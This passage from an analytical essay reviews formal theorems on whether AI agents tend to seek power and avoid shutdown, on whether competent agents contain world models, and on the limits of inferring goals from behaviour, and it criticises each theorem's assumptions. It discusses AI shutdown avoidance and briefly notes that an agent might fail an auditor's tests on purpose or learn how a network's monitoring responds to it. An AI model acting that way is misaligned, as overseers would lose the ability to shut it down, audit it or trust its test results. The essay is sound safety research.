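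Optimality is a demanding assumption. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so under this definition of power, anyone in a ticket shop has the power to win. Turner and colleagues recognise this in an appendix. They also state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they note that some shuffled reward functions are more likely than others because designers try to choose good ones.

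### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any decision procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to choose from the first set, rearranging that setting makes it choose from the second.

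Suppose Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises utility survives in the other four. In general, if each way of assigning utilities that leads to death can be rearranged into *n* that lead to survival, and these sets of *n* do not overlap, then at least *n* assignments lead to survival for each one that leads to death, with *n* equal to 2 in this example.

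The same argument covers very different decision-makers, including one that picks an outcome at random and one whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 and that dies only if the number is 1. It fails for a procedure that chooses death whatever its setting. The argument is now much more general, but its conclusion no longer requires an agent that wants anything. The random picker survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival, which hardly seems like seeking power.

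The prediction can reverse, depending on what the settings control. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* begins with a choice of five actions. Suppose only one of them, climbing down a ladder, keeps the agent alive. A procedure that is retargetable over immediate actions tends to choose one of the other four and die, while one that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction themselves, and regard retargetability over actions as less worrying but also less useful in practice. Anyone applying the theorem to a real AI would first have to establish which kind of retargetability it has.

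Turner and Tadepalli also link retargetability to ability. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as a key. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more, swapping the two rewards sends it after the sword. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce power-seeking agents. Researchers can test the first claim by rearranging the rewards, training again and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. The second claim is about most possible rewards, so it may not hold for the few that a company chooses to train its AI with.

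### Goals that survive training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for what training has ruled out by defining the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour during training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the training levels always have a coin at the far end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are compatible with training. When experimenters moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

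Krakovna and Kramar then consider the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on but cannot return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of these unfamiliar states did not affect its training, so shuffling them produces another compatible goal. The swapping argument then works much as before. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it gets the reward for a state it can keep returning to each time it returns. If there are *n* unfamiliar states it can keep returning to, and it is patient enough for each of them to be worth reaching, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or 90% when *n* is nine.

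The agent must be more patient for a more distant state to qualify. If the agent can reach a state in *k* steps and then stay there, its total discounted number of visits to that state is γ^(*k*−1) ÷ (1 − γ), and the state qualifies if this is greater than 1. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 22 steps. When γ is 0.99, it is 459 steps, so a more patient agent will usually have a larger *n*.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with training. The second assumption is hard to accept because it treats unfamiliar states as unrelated to familiar ones. It implies that an AI that had let people switch it off throughout a thousand hours of training would be no more likely to value shutdown in a new building than an AI without that training. Neural networks are useful largely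 because what they learn in one setting carries over to others, although they may carry over the wrong lesson, as in CoinRun. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related criticism that the result replaces an idealisation about optimality with one about training-compatibility.

### Dropping the reward structure

The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that all these theorems assume too much about an agent's goals and situation to support a claim about agents in general. Most assume that the agent maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. One from 2016 divides the world into regions with fixed rules for how resources grow in each. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) instead uses finite decision trees with choices, chance events and at least three final outcomes. The agent can have any utility function over those outcomes, but it must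 maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls that requirement a substantive assumption and doubts the coherence arguments that others use to justify it.

Each strategy in a decision tree gives a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. From any position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from, and Tarsney treats a larger set as more power. He generates the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about the agent's goals. He makes only three assumptions about the distribution: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no range of utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

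He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. It is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. The grade depends on what makes one set of lotteries "larger" than another:

| The more powerful position's set of lotteries | Highest grade of convergence |
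|---|---|
| Contains all the other's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| Contains the other's set in its interior, so it extends further in every direction | Absolute |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other's set, and more | Weak |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other's set in its interior | Strict |

Survival usually satisfies the first two definitions, because an agent that survives can normally do nothing and get the same lottery its death would have led to, but it also has other options. Free information satisfies at least the first definition, because the agent can always ignore it. The results also imply that if one position is more powerful than another in the second sense, any agent that cares about something will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so these two definitions will rarely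 rank them.

Relabelling allows more comparisons but weakens the conclusion. Suppose going up leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the names of A and B, the upper lottery becomes the first lower one, so going down gives more power in the third sense. But compared with the upper lottery, both lower lotteries only move probability from A to B. An agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the second lower lottery doesn't change the odds that an agent goes down.

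| Theorem | Assumption about the agent | How its goals vary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal for its rewards | All permutations of rewards count equally | Larger regions tend to be optimal |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Retargetable, perhaps with no goals | All permutations of settings count equally | At least *n* settings favour the larger set for each one against |
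| Krakovna and Kramar | Optimal for a learned goal, and patient | Random pick from goals that fit the training | At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals avoid shutdown |
| Tarsney | Maximises expected utility | Any distribution that treats outcomes alike and meets his other conditions | More power is likelier, where a ranking exists |

These results cannot be put in a single order from stronger assumptions to weaker ones. Turner and Tadepalli cover agents that choose at random, which Tarsney does not. Tarsney covers goals that no sum of rewards could express, but leaves out training. Krakovna and Kramar include training, but add a new assumption about how it selects a goal.

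All four rely on some form of symmetry between goals, and only Krakovna and Kramar limit it to states the agent has not met. Symmetry is a substantive assumption, though it looks like an admission of ignorance. If we assume nothing about which goals training produces, the share of trained AIs that would resist shutdown could be anything from 0% to 100%. Symmetry narrows that range, as "missing at random" narrowed Manski's range for unreviewed interactions, and it needs the same kind of defence.

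### Why no complete ranking of power can predict behaviour

Tarsney also proves that the gaps in his ranking cannot all be filled. No ranking that compares every pair of positions can predict the choices of random agents, even if the higher-ranked position only has to be at least as likely to be chosen.

His proof compares the power to rule out an outcome with the power to make one more likely. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

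An agent that is content with every outcome but one has utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If it can exclude the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it can only boost a good one, the bad outcome still has a probability of 1/6, so the agent's expected utility is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome has utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Boosting that outcome gives the agent an expected utility of 1/2, while excluding one of the others gives it only 1/3.

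| Agent | Power to exclude one outcome | Power to boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If an agent's favourite outcome is worth 1 and its least favourite 0, it prefers the power to exclude when the two middle utilities sum to more than 1. Tarsney's conditions allow one distribution in which almost every agent is contented and another in which almost every agent wants only one outcome, so a ranking that puts either position higher is wrong under one of them.

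Giving power a numerical score does not help. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability with which the agent could bring about an outcome in that set. In this example both positions score 31/48, but contented agents would nearly always choose one position, and agents that want a single outcome would nearly always choose the other.

Agents' choices become predictable again near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes the power to exclude and the power to boost, so no agent can do better. Power close to absolute is nearly as attractive. Suppose the agent that wants only one outcome has the power to boost, worth 1/2 to it, and sees a chance to gain the power to bring about any outcome with 99% probability. It would accept up to about a 49% risk of its worst outcome for that chance.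 The contented agent would accept no risk if it already had the power to exclude.

Tarsney concludes that convergence will be more informative if future AIs have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less so if they have to live among many rivals of similar strength. So even a theory that assumes almost nothing about an AI's goals depends on a forecast of the world around it. He thinks the exact probabilities matter little for deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough. But his theorems do not establish that probability for real AIs, because he leaves open whether their goals will be anything close to random.

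### Convergence between plans and first steps

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives an agent random desires but finds much less convergence. The agent has a separate desire for each complete history of the world, which includes the agent's own choices. How much it likes one history is independent of how much it likes the others. The expected value is the same for every history, and the actual value is equally likely to fall above or below it. Under these assumptions, the agent in any one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of two available acts.

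With three or more acts, some may still be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds, under a slightly stronger assumption, that agents favour acts that leave less to chance. An act that might lead to many different histories has an expected value close to the average, so it is less likely to be the best. In his illustration, three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. With *n* acts, each has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen, or 25% for three.

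When decisions come in stages, Gallow also finds biases towards having more choices later and towards keeping one's present desires. However, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. He counts any better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing one of *n* options as a bias towards it, so a biased agent may still be very unlikely to choose that option. He concludes that these results give, at best, weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

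The best reply came from a reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, who described a world in which technology and resources give an agent more control later on, and expected most agents with random desires to acquire them early. Gallow answered that if an agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. He added that more plans begin with a step that increases power, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he did not know which of these two opposing biases would be stronger.

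The reader replied that the right test is whether the best of *all* the plans begins by improving technology, not which of two plans is better. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, while another spends the first step improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan, but the best of all the plans might still nearly always begin by improving technology. Similarly, if stopping now leads to one history and carrying on gives access to nine, random desires are equally likely to favour either history in any pair, but the best of the ten requires carrying on 90% of the time.

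The reader also imagined a world in which neither of Gallow's biases applies, because nothing happens by chance and better technology does not change the number of available actions. The reader still expected most agents in that world to improve their technology first.

This last expectation needs a different assumption about desires. If every history has an independent value, and equally many histories follow each first step, each step is equally likely to lead to the best history. Larger changes become attractive if the agent cares about how things turn out and values similar results similarly, because larger changes can reach results that differ more. Several other readers criticised Gallow's independence assumption for this reason, and they seem right. Someone who wants a tidy kitchen does not have unrelated feelings about two histories that differ only by a crumb. As with coherence arguments,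 the conclusion depends on whether goals concern whole histories or ordinary results.

### Dreamland and shuffled goals

Thorstad raises a similar difficulty about counting states. He replaces shutdown in the two-room map with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each Dreamland state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, and we again give one state on the map a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Entering Dreamland is then the best choice in 100 versions and entering a room in only four, whereas with a single shutdown state the count was one against four.

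The theorem's defenders could accept that most agents would retire to Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. A more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dreams are and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If 100 similar dreams count as one option, we can infer little about how many agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. The same problem affects the figure for trained agents. Describing one place where an agent could stay as 100 separate squares raises *n* from 1 to 100, and the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown from 50% to 99%.

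Defenders can still say that an AI with a task in the outside world would avoid both dreaming and shutdown, since neither gets the task done. This is a good reason to expect shutdown avoidance, but it relies on an assumption about the AI's goals, which fits the "nothing from nothing" principle.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own goals, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both further spots on the left at 2 and both on the right at 1. It will shut down, even though most permutations of its values would lead it to do something else. Similarly, a man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways of assigning these values, 18 would make a crime his best option, but this does not mean that he was lucky to turn out kind unless his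 upbringing could easily have given him the other values.

Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by excluding the permutations that conflict with training. If the man's upbringing had included this choice, the criminal versions of him would be excluded. For choices unlike any in training, they still rely on a random pick, which is the step Thorstad rejects. Tarsney would reply that the randomness represents our ignorance of an AI's goals rather than how easily it could have had others. That is a reasonable starting point, but people who know how a company trained its AI are not completely ignorant. One reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that the actual training procedure produces, and that nobody has shown this distribution to be dangerous. The theorems don't show that it is safe either. Thorstad expects a superintelligent AI with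 imperfect moral learning to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity, which is also a prediction about training.

Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is not the same as pursuing power over people. An agent with great power in the theorem's sense might use it to save whales. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each has absolute power over the order, and none of them has lost power to the others. Conflict is much more likely when agents want different things and refuse to defer, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

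### Turner's warning about reward

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner calls optimal policies a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents" and presents his work on retargetability as a way to extend the theory to real, learned policies. But in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, he argues that a trained AI need not be trying to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli repeat the warning in a footnote. Reward changes the network during training, and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but does not ensure that it will pursue reward there. *The Veto Variable* applies the warning to the power-seeking theorems too, as a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained systems from optimal ones.

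This problem weakens the original theorem most, because that theorem covers only policies that are optimal for their reward function. Krakovna and Kramar avoid it by allowing the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but their result depends on the assumption that the goal is picked at random. The retargetability theorem could also survive, because it depends on how changing the rewards changes what the trained AI does. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change her priorities whether or not she ever thought about the circuitry. For the theorem to apply, though, rearranging the rewards must turn AIs that accept shutdown into AIs that avoid it more often than the reverse. Researchers could test this on small models by training many copies with shuffled rewards and counting how many accept shutdown.

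## Strong results from few assumptions: world models and the limits of inferring goals

The power-seeking theorems all need some assumption about which goals an AI will have, and much of their conclusion depends on it. Richens and colleagues proved that competent agents have a model of their environment, and the computer scientists Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can work out what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. Neither result needs an assumption about the agent's goals or depends on its design or training. Both conclusions sound strong, so they are a good test of whether weak assumptions must lead to weak conclusions.

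### What the world-model theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues use a finite Markov decision process, as Turner and colleagues do, but without rewards. It has at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. This last condition excludes anything irreversible, including the shutdown state in the power-seeking theorems, so their theorem does not cover worlds in which a machine can break for good or a person can die.

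The agent sees the whole state at every step, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A basic goal is to take a certain action or reach a certain kind of state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be chained into sequences, and sequences can be joined with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to complete a series of repairs, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

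Two numbers, *n* and δ, define the agent's competence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is *p*, the estimate is wrong by at most

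√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability | Goal depth *n* | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.9 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 1,801 | 0.9 | 0.053 |
| 0.001 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.0033 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate world model if it does so on deep enough goals. But for an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the possible error is more than three times the probability. Reducing the error to half the probability would take goals of depth about 8,900. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may never have to learn about unlikely transitions. This is a serious gap for safety work, where rare events are often the ones that matter.

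### Reading the odds from either-or goals

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 30% of the time and then swings shut. To find out whether the robot's behaviour reflects that figure, an auditor gives it a goal with two options. It succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than *k* times in ten pushes. The auditor only needs to see whether it first turns left or right.

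| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left when *k* reaches 3, so the auditor estimates the probability as 30%. A worse robot may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the less likely option only when that option is at least half as likely as the other. This allows a mistake when *k* is 2 or 3 but not when it is 1 or 4, so the estimate will be 20%, 30% or 40%. More pushes would narrow the range.

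The auditor can repeat this for every combination of state, action and result. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 such combinations. She doesn't have to look inside the robot, and the same procedure works for any agent that meets the assumptions.

Richens and colleagues also prove a contrasting result about agents whose goals are all immediate. Suppose the robot only has to open the door with one push or pull. It needs to know which works more often, but not how often either works. If both work equally often, pushing is a perfect choice whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%. Even an observer who knows everything a perfect agent of this kind would do cannot put any limit on the probabilities. Agents with only immediate goals can therefore do without a model, so the main theorem is not vacuous in ruling out agents that are good at long sequences but have no model.

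To test the extraction method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on random walks through it. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound for any of them, but the method worked fairly well on average.

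These agents were an easy test, however, because each one learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can find an existing model, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They trained agents that learn only *Q-values*, which are estimates of how much future reward each action will bring, and then searched for the world model that best fitted those estimates. One agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints and had learned to move its fingertip to four positions. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model did almost as well as possible on goals the original agent never had, such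 as making the joints turn at a given speed.

This is good evidence that an agent can contain more knowledge than its training goals would suggest. But the method needs the agent's Q-values and reward functions, while Richens and colleagues need only its choices. Letcher and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the whole state, and they have not tested the method on very large environments.

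### How much competence the theorem assumes

The world-model theorem assumes a lot about an agent's performance. As stated, it requires competence at every goal up to depth *n*, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The proof uses far fewer goals, about *n* for each probability, but they are complicated. For example, the goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" can be met by 176 different sequences of openings and failures.

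*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that much simpler goals are enough. The auditor can ask the robot either to open the door with one push or to fail a certain number of times in a row. If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, the chance of three failures in a row is 34% and the chance of four is 24%. The best robot therefore chooses failure when the number is three and opening when it is four. The auditor can work out from this switch alone that the chance of opening the door with one push is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

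The simpler version shows more clearly why a sceptic might be unimpressed. These goals are bets on how often the door will open, so a robot that bets well must, unsurprisingly, have the odds encoded in its choices. The extension to agents with a partial view strengthens the objection. Because the goals have no time limit, the robot can wander at random after the first turn until it pushes the door again. It could succeed without being able to tell one state from another. The goals therefore test its ability to compare probabilities, but not necessarily its ability to navigate.

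The extension also requires goals to be defined by the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without any information about the transitions. For agents that can randomize, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always does at least half as well as possible, and its choices reveal nothing about the transitions.

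The sceptic is right that the assumption already contains much of the conclusion, as it does in any valid proof. The theorem is still useful because people can measure competence. A safety team can test an AI on many tasks without knowing how it works, and the theorem connects the results to something the team cannot see.

Real agents may not meet the assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that chooses according to its current state and goal cannot satisfy any fixed bound on δ below 1 for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can compound over a long goal, much as rare errors did in the computer with unreliable logic gates.

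This does not contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But it weakens one of the theorem's more striking consequences, that testing deeper goals can make the error in the model as small as we like. That would require competence at every depth, which only perfect agents of this kind have.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. The agent has to be competent only at goals that depend on that transition, and for small δ their error bound is much tighter than the original theorem's. In one test with goals of depth 100, the bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31. In a maze, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops trying to reach the pen and paper.

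The main limitation is that the auditor must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data. She can find out where the agent's model is reliable, but she cannot use the certificate to learn about parts of the world she does not understand. Lu and colleagues therefore call it an audit of limited scope.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, also assume something narrower than general competence. They prove that an agent able to carry out a set of basic intentions stated in language, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, must have a partial model of the world. Together, these results show that a competent agent must model the parts of the world that matter for its goals, so competence at a wider range of goals implies a broader model.

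A world model in this sense may also be less than the term suggests. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

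### One behaviour, several explanations

An agent's model of the world does not reveal the agent's goals. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to drive a simulated car with quite different goals, one to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain speeds. The world models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth.

Richens and colleagues describe a relationship between an agent's environment, goal and policy. Planning derives a policy from the environment and the goal, while their theorem derives the environment from the policy and the goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to infer the goal from the environment and the policy, and some researchers hope to use it to teach AI what people value. It normally relies on the assumption that the person being observed chooses at least roughly well.

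In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what can be inferred without that assumption. They imagine an observer who fully understands the environment and can already predict what a person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The observer has to divide the person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all his biases and mistakes.

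Suppose a man smokes every morning and goes for a run every evening. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What he values | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in the morning and running in the evening score 1, anything else 0 | Always picks the highest score | Smokes, then runs |
| Smoking in the morning and running in the evening score −1, anything else 0 | Always picks the lowest score | Smokes, then runs |
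| Everything scores 0 | Follows a fixed routine | Smokes, then runs |

Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that he values his health but is addicted to nicotine. It makes exactly the same predictions as the other three. Asking him doesn't settle which is right, because his answer is more behaviour that each explanation can be extended to cover. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since there is always some planner that connects them.

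The explanations imply different ways to help him. An AI assistant that accepts the first will keep him supplied with cigarettes, and one that accepts the second may throw away both the cigarettes and his running shoes. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. Suppose throwing out the cigarettes is worth either 1 or −1 to him, and leaving them is worth the opposite. An AI that picks one option may lose 2 points compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average in either case, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

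### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the implausible explanation that a man is perfectly wrong about everything, though such a preference helps with many similar problems. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the everyday explanation of the smoker, with all his values and biases, takes 10,000 bits. A program can use it to work out what he does in every situation, then discard the explanation and keep the behaviour. It can then turn the behaviour into a fixed routine, or into a list that gives each of his actions a score of 1. If these additions take 100 bits, the strange explanations need at most 10,100 bits. The same method works from any starting explanation, so the strange ones can never be much longer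 than the shortest explanation of any kind.

They may well be shorter than the everyday explanation. If the behaviour alone takes 9,000 bits to describe, the fixed routine takes about 9,100, or 900 fewer than the everyday explanation. A rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would then make the routine 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable.

This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the everyday explanation contains a great deal of information that is not in the behaviour, such as the exact strength of each bias. They add that people from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and that one person may judge the same choice rational on one day and irrational on another. These are good reasons to expect a long program. The argument holds only for a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct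 explanation is very short.

The problem with opposite values does not depend on the conjecture. Putting one minus sign in front of the values and another in front of the planner reverses the everyday explanation and adds almost nothing to its length. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a man who values his health from one who hates it and gets every decision backwards.

### What an assumption about rationality adds

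An observer who assumes something about how people choose can infer part of what they want. Suppose a woman picks tea 88% of the time and coffee 12%. Under a common assumption called *noisy rationality*, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Tea's value to her then exceeds coffee's by the natural logarithm of 88 ÷ 12, or about 2.

| Assumption about how she chooses | What her choices reveal |
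|---|---|
| None | Nothing about her preferences |
| She more often picks what she values more | Tea is worth more to her than coffee |
| She is noisily rational, with a known amount of noise | Tea is worth about 2 units more |

As with Manski's ranges, each stronger assumption gives a more precise answer. Even the last row does not determine her exact values, since values of 2 and 0 would produce the same choices as values of 7 and 5. An AI choosing drinks for her needs only the difference, so this does no harm.

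Joar Skalse, who helped lead the work on guaranteed safe AI, and several colleagues have since studied which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart under assumptions like these. For a noisily rational agent in a known environment, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One comes from rewards that cancel out. If a woman's walk home always ends at her front door, and delay doesn't reduce her rewards, a bonus of 5 for entering the park and a penalty of 5 for leaving it don't affect her route. This ambiguity is also harmless, since an AI planning the walk would choose the same route with or without the bonus and penalty.

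The other kind can cause trouble. Suppose a bakery sells a mystery bag that is equally likely to contain a croissant or a bun. An observer can learn from a customer's purchases what the bag is worth to him on average, but not what each item is worth. A croissant might be worth 10 and a bun nothing, or each might be worth 5. The difference starts to matter when an AI finds a shop that sells croissants alone. Partial knowledge of someone's values can therefore be good enough in the environment where an observer learned it, but fail when a capable AI changes what is possible.

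Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. Watching an irrational agent in more environments may not help, because its mistakes could still explain anything it does.

A wrong assumption can be worse than a weak one. If the smoker lights up on 88% of mornings, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that smoking is worth 2 units more to him than abstaining. Watching him on more mornings will make the observer more confident in this conclusion, even if the smoker would pay a great deal to stop. Random errors tend to average out, but addiction pushes his choices the same way every day.

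### Using results that rule things out

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes little about the inside of an agent and compensates by assuming a lot about its performance. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without assumptions about a person's rationality, an observer cannot infer anything about what the person wants. This is a strong and informative result about the limits of inference from weak assumptions, but it does not reveal any particular agent's goals.

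Neither result provides a design, but each can rule designs out. Suppose a developer wants an AI agent that can carry out any long task in a company's computer network but has no knowledge of how the network's monitoring responds to its actions. If some of those tasks depend on the monitoring, and the network roughly fits the theorem's assumptions, no agent can meet both requirements. The developer could limit the agent to immediate goals or accept that it will be bad at tasks involving the monitoring. Either choice would make this ignorance possible, but the agent might still learn about the monitoring.

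An auditor could use the extraction method to find out what an agent knows, but it gives much better evidence of knowledge than of ignorance. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may have a good model and still fail the tests because it plans badly, and Lu and colleagues make no claim about the transitions they cannot certify. An agent might also fail on purpose. The theorem covers only agents that do well on the auditor's goals, so the auditor could then extract a false model. These problems limit the method's use in safety cases, where a developer often needs to show that an AI does not know how to do something.

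Richens and colleagues also suggest that extracted models could help with proposals such as guaranteed safe AI, which need accurate models of complicated environments. A capable agent might contain a model of a system that no human has managed to describe. However, the auditor still has to specify the states and actions in her either-or goals, so the extracted model will omit any side effect that nobody thought to list.

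Reviewers can use the result about inferring goals to assess any plan to teach AI human values from behaviour, by asking which assumption distinguishes the intended values from their exact opposite. If the designers answer that the AI will work it out from more data about people's choices, the plan cannot succeed as described. A reviewer can conclude this without studying the learning algorithm, much as an investor can use Carnot's limit to reject an engine.

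The mathematics also applies to an AI whose goals people want to discover. Perfect behaviour in every test is compatible with many goals. Developers can reasonably dismiss the possibility that a capable AI is perfectly anti-rational, because they selected it for getting things right. But this is already an assumption based on the AI's training, and it does not exclude a goal that matches the intended one in every test, as in the CoinRun example.

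The theorem's assumptions also suggest ways around it. The observer sees only behaviour, but researchers can also study an AI's training or internal workings. They will still need some account of what counts as a goal. The observer also tries to recover the whole reward function, which some methods do not need. A quantilizer, for example, limits expected harm even when its scores for actions are wrong.

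If a method does need to learn what people want, someone has to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are plausible and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The theorem proves that an AI would need them too, but it doesn't help anyone write them down.

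## What must be added before Goodhart categories and causal diagrams predict anything

The theorem about inferring goals can rule out a design by itself, but many tools that assume little are not theorems. Two of the most widely used are Goodhart categories, which list ways that proxies fail, and causal diagrams of incentives. Both apply to almost any AI system, but neither can be used to predict anything until someone adds an assumption or a measurement.

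Manheim and Garrabrant named their four kinds of proxy failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and the example can be stretched to cover all four:

- *Regressional*: height is only partly related to ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
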